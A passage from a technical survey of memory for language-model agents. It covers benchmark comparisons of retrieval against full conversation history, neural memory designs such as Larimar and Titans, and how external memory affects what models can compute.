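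Search does worse when the evidence is scattered. On LongMemEval questions that involved dates, spanned several sessions, or had no answer in the history, BM25 scored 10.2 points lower than using the full history. For LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, it found only about 13% of the relevant passages.

*When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) cites another test, on 699 LoCoMo questions, in which verbatim passages beat extracted facts by 15.9 points. Bering (2026), in *ZenBrain*, compared searching stored text with providing the full history on LongMemEval. GPT-4o mini answered 52.2% of the questions correctly with the full history, about 105,700 input tokens per question. Three search-based systems scored between 47.2% and 48.4% with about 1,000 tokens. One of them was Mem0 with extraction turned off, so it stored the original text.

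Letta had the model direct the search. The company put the LoCoMo conversations into files and gave an agent, running on GPT-4o mini, tools to search them by meaning or by exact text. The agent had to start with a search and could then rephrase its query and search again any number of times. For a question about how a man named Calvin stays motivated after setbacks, it might search for "Calvin motivation setbacks". The agent scored 74.0%, while Mem0's developers had reported 68.5% for their best version.

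This is the test behind Letta's argument for familiar tools. The software also computed embeddings of the files automatically, so this was vector search with repeated queries, not just a folder of text. Letta doesn't state which judge graded the answers, so the comparison with Mem0's own figure is shaky. The two companies compete, and they were already in dispute over LoCoMo scores that Mem0 had published for MemGPT, which Letta's team built. Letta could not work out how that test was run and says Mem0 did not respond to its questions.

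In any case, the agent wrote nothing, so this was a test of search, as the original MemGPT experiment was.

### PRO-LONG: a log that an agent searches with code

An agent that takes thousands of actions can produce a record far larger than any context window. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent can still work from the complete log. After every action, a program appends an entry to a text file with the action's number, the score, the agent's short plan, the action and the resulting game state. The agent reads the log with text search or Python programs it writes.

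By the four tests, the log is not a memory unit, because the model doesn't control what goes in and has no command for changing an entry. But the model can write notes in other files, so it is possible to compare the two kinds of memory.

The main benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The 25 public games take place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The score for a level depends on the number of actions, a, compared with the number that a fairly good human player needs, h:

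S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore gets 25% for the level.

The baseline was the same coding agent without the log, though it could still save notes and programs and often did. With up to 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. When the researchers deleted all the agent's own files after every call to the model, the baseline fell to 19.9%, but the agent with the log still scored 40.7%. The notes the agent chose to save therefore helped when it had no other record, but added almost nothing when it had the log.

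The log was only useful with the right tools:

| Tools available to GPT-5.5 | Score with the log |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Also text search | 27.2% |
| Also Python | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

In one game, an agent running on Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulation of the rules as it understood them. It replayed all its recorded actions in the simulation, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule that didn't fit. A summary of earlier play would not have worked, because the comparison needs the exact boards.

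Compaction did not lower the score with the log either. Some logs reached 320,000 lines, and the agent had only a small part of them in its context at any time. When the researchers made compaction start at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the score with the log rose slightly to 44.3%, while the baseline got worse.

With Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 actions, PRO-LONG averaged 94.6%, or 97.4% when counting only the better of two attempts at each game. It also helped in NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each agent played five games in a row, and those with the log could look up how they had died before. GPT-5.6's best score over the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

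The log made little difference in games where the agent can tell what to do from the current board. Carefully maintained knowledge may also work slightly better than the log in some cases. WorldModeler, a system that instructs the agent to keep a simulation of the game up to date, scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, although it used 5.8 times as many tokens.

Games suit this method unusually well because every entry has the same format and a program can compare two boards exactly. A conversation is harder to search with code. A user who asks about "that place we discussed" gives the program no useful search term, since the relevant message may not contain the word "place". Even with a complete log, the model must still work out which of two conflicting entries is current.

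### Nine weeks of history

In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) tested how the comparison changes as a history grows. In his test, a program first generates the facts of a fictional user's life, including when each one starts and stops being true. A language model then writes chats and emails that contain these facts, and the questions and answers come from the original list. More commonly, a model writes the conversations first and someone extracts the answers afterwards, which can introduce mistakes.

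For 14 users with short histories, the full history scored 97.9% and the best memory system 96.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. That memory system stored facts in a graph, kept dated records of events, compiled both into a short overview and fetched additional facts for each question.

Six other users had histories of nine weeks. At the end, the result depended on which model graded the answers:

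| Judge | Hybrid memory | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2% | 84.0% |

Neither approach was clearly more accurate, but by week nine the full history used about twice as many tokens per question. It might still cost less, because the history is the same text every time and can be cached. With a 90% discount on cached tokens, 5,000 repeated tokens cost less than 2,500 new ones.

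The full histories were short, ranging from about 2,800 to 5,200 tokens. At that rate, a user would take more than 30 years to fill a one-million-token window. The study therefore can't show what happens when a history becomes too long to read comfortably, which is the situation memory systems are designed for.

Spencer's study is more informative about what goes wrong inside a memory. One system kept its notes within a fixed size by discarding older material. Its accuracy on the earliest facts fell from 96.3% in week three to 72.2% in week nine, while a model given the full history answered 160 of 162 such questions correctly over the whole period. Spencer also checked how accurately two extraction methods had recorded each fact in the short histories. When a fact was missing or distorted, the system failed the question 24.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the record was accurate.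 He points out that some facts may be hard both to record and to answer questions about.

Spencer designed the hybrid, which he released as an open-source library, after seeing results on the short histories. He generated the nine-week histories only after the design was final, so they are the fairer test.

### What the benchmarks can show

Language models grade most of these tests, and they make mistakes. Spencer cites an audit that found errors in 99 of 1,540 LoCoMo reference answers, or 6.4%. In the same audit, a judge model accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers. If the error rate is similar for the rest of LoCoMo, a perfect system with a perfect judge would score about 94%, and the full history's 92.85% is already close to that.

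His own two judges, Claude and DeepSeek, agreed on 88% of 8,985 answers. Claude was more lenient, accepting 1,029 answers that DeepSeek rejected and rejecting only 54 that DeepSeek accepted. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* found that changing only the grading instructions moved one system's LoCoMo score from 60% to 78%. The order of six systems stayed nearly the same under three sets of instructions, although the top two swapped places once. Rankings within one study are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons of scores from different studies, and Letta's comparison with Mem0 uses only scores from different studies.

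Many benchmarks are also too short. A LongMemEval history of 102,000 tokens now fills a tenth of a large window, and a LoCoMo conversation less than 2%. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* proposes that every study report the gap

Δ = score with memory − score with full history

using the same model and judge for both. In the March comparison with GPT-5-mini, Δ was −35.2 points on LoCoMo, −33.4 on LongMemEval and −7.3 on PersonaMem v2. A negative gap doesn't make a memory pointless, since it may still be cheaper or easier to correct, but it does mean that accuracy on that test is no argument for having one. LongMemEval also has a version with more than a million tokens per history, which would be a much better test of the case for a memory.

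The gap also varies greatly with the model. These LongMemEval results come from three studies:

| Answering model | Full history | Mem0 | Mem0's stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | 49.0% | Facts extracted by GPT-5-nano |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 66.6% | 59.4% | Facts extracted by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 47.2% | Original text |

The judges differed, so scores are only roughly comparable across rows. Still, most of the variation is in the full-history column. The better a model reads a long text, the more it loses when a memory system gives it 20 short facts instead. The March study, which found a large gap, paired the strongest reader in the table with a very cheap extraction model. Future models will probably read long histories better, but they will also extract better facts, so the gap could grow or shrink.

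Finally, simple bugs can change results by as much as the effects researchers are trying to measure. Bering published a comparison of his system with others and later found two errors in his test code. One had left Letta without results for 59 of 500 questions. The other had left old data in Mem0's store between questions, so 89.8% of the facts Mem0 retrieved came from other people's histories. After he fixed the second error, one judge's rating of the text Mem0 retrieved rose from 0.37 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and his system no longer had a clear lead over either competitor.

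## Memory built into the network

Logs, folders of notes and tables of triples all return text, which the model must process in its context window. Other systems store information as vectors or weights that the network reads and writes directly, without commands.

*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) argues that text may not be the most compact way to store information, and that complex conversations are hard to turn into triples. When the memory is made of numbers, training can also adjust the reading, the writing and the rest of the network together if a bad read leads to a wrong answer, whereas the MemLLM team had to construct examples of correct queries. The model also doesn't have to produce a correct command, and its output doesn't have to be parsed. In principle, vectors could hold things that are hard to put into words, such as the tone a user prefers, although most tests of these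 memories cover plain facts.

### The Neural Turing Machine

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a neural network to a memory of 128 rows, each holding 20 numbers. At each step, the network gives every row i a share w(i), and the shares add up to 1. A read returns the weighted sum of the rows M(i):

r = Σ w(i) · M(i)

A write first erases and then adds. The network produces an erase vector e and an add vector a, and each row changes in proportion to its share:

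M′(i) = M(i) · (1 − w(i) · e) + w(i) · a

Suppose the memory has two rows, (4, 0) and (0, 2), with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. A read returns 0.9 × (4, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 2) = (3.6, 0.2), which is close to the first row. The network then writes (0, 5) with the same shares and an erase vector of (1, 1):

| | Before | After erasing | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (share 0.9) | (4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 4.5) |
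| Row 2 (share 0.1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.8) | (0, 2.3) |

The new item has mostly replaced row 1, but it has also altered row 2. The design deliberately blurs access across rows so that every small adjustment to the network during training has a small, measurable effect. If the network had to pick exactly one row, a slight adjustment would either change nothing or switch abruptly to another row, leaving no measure of which small adjustments help.

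The researchers trained the system to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors. It then copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, while a standard recurrent network got rapidly worse beyond 20. On a sequence of 120, it duplicated one vector, which shifted everything after it. The researchers cleared the memory before each sequence, so nothing stored carried over to the next one.

Larger memories were hard to train. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines*, attributed this to the depth of the calculation, since training has to trace an error back through every step of a sequence, and each step involves the whole memory. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, found that training often worked with a small memory but was difficult with a large one. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) notes that in several public versions the training calculations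 sometimes failed, producing values that were not numbers. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, reduced the computation by having each step use only a few rows of the memory. Their version ran 1,000 times faster and needed 3,000 times less computer memory.

### Larimar: writing a fact in one calculation

Das, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Larimar*, attached a memory matrix to an existing language model. Training teaches the model to use the matrix, but adding a fact later requires no training:

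1. An encoder network turns the fact into a vector z.
2. A formula compares z with a fixed reference matrix to compute an address w, which gives a weight to each of the memory's 512 rows.
3. A second formula changes the memory M so that reading at address w returns something close to z.
4. When a question arrives, the system encodes it, computes an address and reads the memory. The result goes into every layer of the language model, which then generates the answer.

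The update in step 3 is

C′ = C + α · wᵀw

M′ = M + α · C′⁻¹ · wᵀ · (z − wM)

The bracketed term is the difference between the new vector and what the memory already returns at that address. C records how earlier writes have used the rows. Setting α to 1 writes a fact, and setting it to −1 removes one. After each update, M is the least-squares solution, which minimizes the total squared error over all facts currently stored.

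In a memory that holds a single number, with every address equal to 1, writing the value 10 gives C = 1 and M = 10. Then writing 4 gives C = 2 and M = 10 + ½ × (4 − 10) = 7, the average of the two values. Removing the 10 gives C = 1 and M = 7 − (10 − 7) = 4, the same as if only 4 had been written.

Larimar recalled nearly 100% of up to 512 new facts, one for each row, and 82% of 1,024. In a timing test, it made changes at least four times as fast as either of two knowledge editing methods. Das and colleagues also deleted one fact from a full memory of 512 and wrote "unknown" in its place. On one set of facts, the smaller of their two models then recalled the deleted fact 0.1% of the time and the others 99.7% of the time. With 1,024 facts, recall of the others fell to 79%, and on a second set of facts to 52%.

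In most of the experiments, a detector separate from the matrix first determines whether a question concerns a stored fact. One version of the detector keeps an embedding of every fact and searches for the closest one, so it is itself a small vector store.

### Titans: writing what is surprising

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replaced the matrix with a small neural network whose weights keep changing while the system is in use. The system computes a key k and a value v from each token and measures how badly the memory M predicts the value:

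loss = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this loss, written ∇, shows how the error changes with each of the memory's weights. Behrouz and colleagues treat it as a measure of surprise, and the memory changes accordingly:

S′ = η · S − θ · ∇

M′ = (1 − α) · M + S′

Here θ sets how much a surprise changes the memory, and α is the fraction of old content that fades. The term with η carries over some of the earlier surprise, so the memory also stores what follows a surprising passage. To read, the system runs a query vector through the memory without changing the memory's weights.

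Suppose a memory has one weight, which starts at 0, and the key is 1, the value is 10 and θ is 0.25, with no carry-over or fading. The gradient is −20, so the weight moves to 5. If the same fact appears again, the gradient is −10 and the weight moves to 7.5. The memory changes less when a fact is familiar, but a single mention stores the fact only partly.

The best version of Titans found a piece of information hidden in 16,000 tokens of other text between 95% and 98% of the time, depending on the task. DeltaNet, an earlier network with a fixed-size memory, found it between 0% and 71% of the time. Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens. They respond to doubts about capacity by arguing that letting old information fade makes room for new information, and that a memory with several layers holds more than a matrix. When they removed the fading,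 accuracy on a long-text test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%, and a single-layer memory scored about as low. The largest model they trained had only 760 million weights.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tested the system independently in *Titans Revisited* and got less encouraging results. They rebuilt it from its description because the original code was not public. The network did better with the memory than without it, but the full system did not always beat standard networks. They then froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from new text. Accuracy barely changed over 50 passes through the text and then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen part kept producing the same keys and values while the memory changed, so the two no longer matched.

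The memory does not normally carry anything into a new session either. *ATLAS* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of memory, notes that what the memory learned typically does not carry over to a new context once it is cleared. A developer could presumably save the memory's weights between sessions, but these experiments do not test that.

### Which designs can take in new facts

*MEMORYLLM* (2024) adds a pool of memory vectors to every layer of a language model. To take in a passage, the network processes it together with the most recent memory vectors, adds the resulting vectors to the pool and drops the same number of old ones at random. In M+, its successor, each layer's pool has 10,240 vectors, and each update replaces 256 of them. At that rate, half of the vectors from a passage are gone after about 27 updates.

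M+ moves the dropped vectors to a larger store, and a trained retriever brings back the relevant ones. This extended recall from under 20,000 tokens to over 160,000. M+ also beat the Llama model it was built on at answering questions about whole books, but the comparison put Llama at a disadvantage. The books averaged 192,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues limited Llama's window to 16,000 because they lacked the resources to train M+ at Llama's full 128,000.

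Two designs from 2026 are also called memories but cannot store new facts during a conversation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a lookup table inside a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table accounts for 5.7 billion of the model's 26.7 billion weights. At two of the model's layers, the last two or three tokens determine which entries the network fetches, so "New York" always leads to the same ones. The network therefore doesn't have to use computation to recognize common phrases. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) notes that a program can also fetch the entries early and keep them in cheaper storage, since their location depends only on the tokens. Engram is still parametric memory because the table's contents are learned during training, although the network looks them up by address.

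*MeMo* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts new knowledge into a second, smaller language model. A generator model turns a collection of documents into question-answer pairs, including some that combine several documents, and the researchers train the small model on these pairs. The main model stays unchanged and sends the small one questions in ordinary language. The news site VentureBeat reports that MeMo scored 53.58% on questions about long narratives, compared with 23.21% for the best retrieval system tested.

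Writing to the memory is slow, however. Preparing the questions took about 240 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips, and training took another 180. To add documents later, the researchers train a new memory model on them and merge its weights into the old one, which lowers accuracy by 11% to 19% compared with retraining on everything. The researchers prefer RAG when the answer is in a single document or there is a well-defined source. VentureBeat says RAG is also better for information that changes quickly.

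| Design | Form of the memory | New facts after training | Removing a chosen fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larimar | Matrix with 512 rows | Yes, in one calculation | Yes, given the original fact |
| Titans | Weights of a small network | Yes, at every token | No; old content fades |
| MemoryLLM, M+ | Vectors in every layer | Yes, passage by passage | No; vectors leave by chance or age |
| Engram | Lookup table | Only by further training | No direct way |
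| MeMo | Separate language model | Only by further training | No direct way |

### Interference between similar facts

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, argue that memories of this kind mix up similar facts. They analyze a simple memory that adds every fact to one matrix, with a key k as its address and a value v as its content. A query for fact j returns

vⱼ (kⱼ · kⱼ) + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), summed over all other facts i

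The first term is the right answer, and the sum is interference from every fact with a similar key. If the keys were all at right angles to each other, the sum would be zero. But embeddings of related facts are similar by design, so interference grows as related facts accumulate.

If two facts have keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose similarity is 0.6, and values 10 and 4, a query for the first returns 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 12.4 instead of 10, and a query for the second returns 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 instead of 4. In the team's experiments, accuracy collapsed with as few as five facts when their average similarity was above 0.6, and with 20 to 75 facts when their similarity was moderate.

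Zahn and colleagues go too far in concluding that no increase in a model's capacity can overcome this. Their simple memory, a stand-in for systems like Titans, just adds facts up, whereas Titans and Larimar both compare the new value with what the memory already returns and store a correction. In the example, a least-squares memory would hold the numbers 10 and −2.5. The first key then returns 10 and the second returns 0.6 × 10 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, both exactly right. This can work as long as there are no more facts than rows, which fits Larimar's near-perfect recall up to 512 facts and its decline after that. Very similar keys would still make the answers sensitive to small errors.

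Zahn and Chana also tested Titans itself in their study of exact keys. They used a very small version, with vectors of 128 numbers, and gave it 10, 25 or 50 facts:

| Test | Titans |
|---|---|
| Facts stored, judged by the training loss | 100% |
| Right answer among several choices | 45–85% |
| Right answer without choices | 0–40% |

Titans had apparently stored the facts but often could not return them on demand. This doesn't contradict the designers' results, because finding one odd item in unrelated text is a different task from telling dozens of facts apart. The result is also weak evidence about Titans in general. Zahn and Chana were promoting a rival store, and their paper doesn't link to the code or give the number of choices, so readers can't tell whether 45% is better than guessing. The mismatch that Di Nepi and colleagues describe could also produce this pattern without any interference.

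### Inspection, deletion and changing models

Supporters of explicit stores also object that these memories, like edited weights, are hard to inspect. Wang and colleagues concede that text is easier for people to understand. *MeMo* (2025), which describes an unrelated system with the same name, claims that its stacked memory matrices are "transparent and editable by design", but its experiments show only that the matrices can memorize sequences of tokens.

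Larimar is the best answer to the objection about deletion, but whoever deletes a fact has to supply it, because the formula needs the fact's vector and address. Removing everything about a customer would therefore require a separate list of what the system had stored. Removing a fact from the matrix also leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. When Das and colleagues used the memory to block answers the model already knew, by writing "unknown" for each one, reworded questions still drew out the answer within 20 attempts in 17.6% of cases, compared with 29% and 49% for two knowledge editing methods.

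Finally, any language model can use a text file, but it usually can't use vectors from another network. Quek and colleagues avoid this problem by having their two models communicate in text. *Memorilla* (2026) criticizes MemoryLLM and M+ for this limitation and proposes a compromise. An embedding model encodes each document once, and a trained component turns the parts relevant to a question into input vectors for an unchanged language model. Those vectors still have to suit that particular model, so a developer who switched models would probably have to retrain the component, but would not have to encode the documents again.

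## What a writable memory adds to computation

The memories described so far hold information that a model may need later. A model can also use memory as working space for a calculation, as a person uses paper for long division. Some researchers argue that this extends what a language model can compute, regardless of the facts it has learned.

### The limits of a bounded window

Computer scientists compare what machines can compute with what a Turing machine can, a model Alan Turing described in the 1930s. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Under the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine,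 and a system with the same power is called Turing-complete.

A language model with a fixed context window lacks this power. If its vocabulary has V tokens and its window holds N of them, the window can contain at most Vᴺ different texts. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same text always leads to the same next token, so the model must stop or start repeating itself within Vᴺ steps.

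Models don't come close to this limit in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of one million, Vᴺ has about 4.7 million digits. A laptop also has a finite number of states. Models run out of room for intermediate results long before they exhaust the possible texts.

### Schuurmans's construction

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a store outside the window removes the limit. He used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and did not change any of them. The store is an associative memory, which links names to values. One of its entries holds the next prompt. A short program repeats four steps:

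1. It fetches the next prompt from the store, and stops if the entry is "halt".
2. It fills gaps in the prompt with values from the store, such as the symbol in the current cell of the tape.
3. It sends the prompt to the model.
4. It scans the model's output for assignments and carries them out in the store. One of them sets the next prompt.

The prompts simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. The store holds the tape, with one entry per cell, and a number for the head's position. Each state has its own prompt. In state A, for example, the machine always moves right. If it reads 0, it writes 0 and switches to state B. If it reads 1, it writes 1 and stays in state A. When the cell contains 1, the prompt ends with something like this, in simplified form:

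result = "write 0, move right, go to B"

if 1==1 then result = "write 1, move right, go to A"

The condition is true, so the model should output the second instruction. If the cell contained 0, the condition would be 0==1, and the model should output the first.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model gave the right output each time. If the store matches the Turing machine before a cycle, the correct output makes it match afterward, so by induction the simulation stays exact however long it runs.

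### Which part does the computing

The model only evaluates a condition and copies one of two instructions. The program fetches and stores symbols and tracks the head's position, while the external memory provides unlimited space. Schuurmans restricted the program to operations that a finite machine can perform, so that it could not be universal by itself. A table with 29 rows could replace the model, so the result shows that the combined system is universal but proves very little about the model's ability to reason.

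In 2023, some other models failed even this small task, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers when he used "if-then-else" instead of "if-then".

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) acknowledge in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that the earlier program did some of the computation. They removed the program's parsing and the associative memory. In their version, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the start of a long text, its output goes onto the end, and the window moves forward by one symbol, so the text works as a queue. They checked that the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to simulate the same universal machine.

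They describe this as universal computation without external memory, but whether it is depends on what counts as external memory. The text grows longer than the window, so something outside the model has to hold the rest until the window reaches it. Universality also requires this growth. For some rules the model outputs two symbols while the window advances by one. If it only ever output one, the working space could never exceed the length of the original input.

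Cui, Wei and He (2026) generalize this point in *Position*, arguing that the power of a fixed model depends heavily on context management, the software that decides what goes into the window. If that software summarizes old text, the system has constant working space, and if it appends one token per step to a queue, the space is proportional to the input. More flexible methods can make the system Turing-complete. Cui, Wei and He also note that if the software can run Python, the system is Turing-complete whatever model it contains. This makes universality trivial for the many current agents that can run code.

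### PENCIL: deleting finished work

A universal machine may still be hopelessly slow or need far too much space. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, dealt with one of these costs, the length of the context. Models that reason step by step write their intermediate work into the context window, where it normally stays. PENCIL trains a model to produce special tokens that mark where a subproblem starts, where its answer starts and where the answer ends. When the last of these appears, a program deletes the work and keeps the answer:

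context + work + answer → context + answer

Subproblems can contain further subproblems. To check whether a logical formula can be true, for instance, the model might first assume that one variable is true and work through the consequences. It then keeps only the result and repeats the process assuming the variable is false.

If a Turing machine needs T steps and S cells of tape, PENCIL can provably do the same computation with a number of tokens proportional to T and a context proportional to S. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning needs a context proportional to T, which is often vastly larger than S. If the model deleted text after every token, rewriting the part it must keep would take too long, so in the proof it waits until the text is about twice as long as that part.

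| Problem | Longest context without deletion | Longest context with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Logical formula with 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens |
| The same with "for all" and "there exists" | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens |
| Einstein's puzzle, a logic puzzle about five houses | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens |

A model with 25 million weights and a 2,048-token window solved 97% of the five-house puzzles with PENCIL. The same model with ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved 25%, little better than guessing among five residents.

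PENCIL has no memory unit, since everything it keeps is in the context. If a subproblem comes up again after the model has deleted the work, the model has to solve it again.

### Repeated work and the Fibonacci numbers

The Fibonacci numbers show how expensive that can be. Each is the sum of the two before it:

F(n) = F(n−1) + F(n−2), with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1

A recursive procedure for F(10) calls itself for F(9) and F(8). But the call for F(9) also needs F(8), so the procedure computes F(8) twice, F(7) three times and F(6) five times. The total number of calls is

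C(n) = 1 + C(n−1) + C(n−2), with C(0) = C(1) = 1

which gives C(10) = 177. If the procedure stores each result, it needs only 2n − 1 = 19 calls, of which 11 compute a new value and eight fetch an old one. For F(30), the numbers are 2,692,537 and 59.

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) analyzes the worst case, in which each of N steps depends on all the earlier ones. An agent that breaks a task into subtasks but can't look up old results needs at least 2ᴺ⁻¹ operations. An agent that can look them up checks each dependency once, for a total of N(N − 1)/2 lookups. With 20 steps, that is at least 524,288 operations compared with 190 lookups, though each lookup takes somewhat longer as the store grows.

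However, the saving depends on the method. A loop that keeps only the last two Fibonacci numbers computes F(10) in nine additions without a store.

### RCMEM: storing results

In *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026) added a store to PENCIL and called the result RCMEM. The model learns extra tokens for reading and writing. When it finishes a subproblem, it writes the answer to the store under a label. When the subproblem comes up again, it issues a read command, and a program inserts the stored value into the context. PENCIL's deletion rule then removes the commands along with the rest of the work. If the model tries to read an empty entry, the program removes the attempt and the model calculates the value itself.

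The team tested RCMEM on three problems. One was the knapsack problem, in which the model chooses the items with the highest total value that stay within a weight limit. Subproblems recur because different choices can leave the same capacity. For example, packing items of 1 kg and 2 kg leaves as much capacity as packing one of 3 kg. Simple recursion takes up to about 2ᴺ steps for N items, while a store limits this to about N × W, where W is the capacity. W averaged 18 in these tests so, leaving out constant factors, seven items need 128 steps without a store and 126 with one, while ten items need 1,024 without and 180 with. This fits the results well, since RCMEM's solutions were slightly longer than PENCIL's for small problems and became shorter at about seven items.

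The second problem was to find the length of the longest common subsequence of two strings, meaning the longest series of letters that appears in both in the same order. Its subproblems recur constantly, and RCMEM needed at most a tenth as many tokens and iterations as PENCIL at every size.

The third was to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. The team used the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which already avoids repeated work, so the store had none to eliminate. Each update required two reads and a write, which tripled the number of iterations and doubled the number of tokens.

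### Accuracy and time

On the knapsack problem, the store improved accuracy as well as speed. These are the results for ten items with a 512-token window:

| Model size | Accuracy, PENCIL | Accuracy, RCMEM | Time, PENCIL | Time, RCMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million weights | 28% | 38% | 7.9 s | 6.5 s |
| 3.17 million | 74% | 92% | 16.1 s | 8.9 s |
| 25.2 million | 74% | 97% | 24.6 s | 10.2 s |

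With four items there was little difference in accuracy, and RCMEM was slower at all three sizes.

Shorter solutions are easier to learn, so the gain might not come from the store itself. To check, Sung and colleagues trained a 3.17-million-weight model on RCMEM's shorter solutions but disconnected the store, so the model had to predict each stored value. Its accuracy with ten items was 64%, compared with 92% with the store and 74% for ordinary PENCIL. The stored values therefore matter, but the test puts the disconnected model at a disadvantage because its training examples never showed it how to recalculate a value it could no longer look up.

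On common subsequences, both systems eventually reached 100%, but RCMEM needed fewer training examples. On shortest paths, the smaller model was more accurate without the store. The larger model did better with the store on networks of four points and about equally well with or without it on networks of six, but using the store took roughly three times as long.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-2 on knapsack solutions. (The paper gives the model's size as 124 million weights in one place and 1,024 million in another.) GPT-2 started more slowly than the small models but overtook them with more training, which shows that a pretrained model can learn the commands. The team didn't compare this setup with GPT-2 using PENCIL alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the store helps GPT-2.

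### Does memory make new problems solvable?

Sung and colleagues state that an external memory does not fundamentally change which problems their model can solve and only makes some solutions more efficient. This seems to contradict Schuurmans, who attributes the system's universality to its memory.

The two claims rest on different assumptions about the window. Schuurmans keeps the window fixed and lets the store grow. PENCIL has no store, so its proof requires a window that grows with the space the problem needs. If the window can always grow, adding a store makes no new problems solvable. But a real model has a fixed window, and Cui and colleagues argue that a proof with a growing window applies to a family of models, with a larger model for each larger problem. For a single model with a fixed window, a growing store does make new problems solvable. RCMEM's test problems were small enough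 for PENCIL to solve many of them without a store, so the experiments are evidence only about efficiency and reliability.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes a design between these two, in which a model calls itself on a subproblem in a fresh context while the unfinished contexts wait in outside storage. The paper proves that the number of steps such a system can handle grows exponentially with the size of its window. But the basic design does not store results for reuse, so the system repeats work unless something is added to store them.

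### Neural Paging

*Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) formalizes an agent with external memory as five parts: a language model, a context window of K tokens, an external memory, a policy that decides which blocks of text to keep in the window, and a function that retrieves blocks. At each step, the model generates a token, and the policy can then remove blocks from the window or fetch new ones.

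They restate Schuurmans's result for this agent and make its conditions explicit. The memory must grow with the input, and the agent must be able to fetch a block by its exact address in a fixed number of queries. A file path or database key guarantees this, but vector search does not, because it returns the blocks most similar to the query. Computation therefore gives a strong reason to prefer exact lookup, which recall does not.

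The rest of the paper is about choosing which blocks to keep. Like MemGPT, it borrows from operating systems, but it uses a small separate network to make this choice, so that the language model only has to handle the task. The ideal policy removes the block whose next use is furthest in the future, which nobody can know in advance. In a simulation with 64 blocks and room for eight, the requested block was missing 12.1% of the time under this policy. Removing the least recently used block raised this to 22.6%, and removing the least frequently used one raised it to 57.7%, because that policy kept blocks that had been used often earlier. The simulation included neither the proposed network nor a language model.

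The paper also claims a large reduction in computation, from about N² operations for a task of N tokens to N × K², where K is the window size in tokens. This is a reduction only if N is greater than K². With a window of 8,000 tokens, the task would have to exceed 64 million tokens, although software that reuses earlier processing could reduce the computation. Chen and Liu point out that any method with a fixed window gets the same reduction, even one that discards old text.

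### Evidence from larger models

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, tested larger models than RCMEM did. They also proved that no single model of the usual type, with numbers of limited precision, can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even if it reasons step by step. The cause is rounding. Once an input is long enough, the numbers that encode the tokens' positions start to repeat, and very small values in the calculation become zero. In a separate result, they showed that even with unlimited precision, a single token's influence on the output fades as the input grows. For n tokens and L layers, it is at most proportional to

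(ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

Changing one digit in a very long sum changes the correct answer, but it may hardly affect the model's output.

In their experiment, the memory holds an arithmetic expression. The model picks the next operation, a program retrieves the two numbers, the model calculates the result, and the program writes it back into the expression. The researchers compared this agent with a single request in which the model could reason in text. For expressions with 30 operations, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. For short expressions, it was sometimes no better or even worse, because every additional step is another chance for a mistake.

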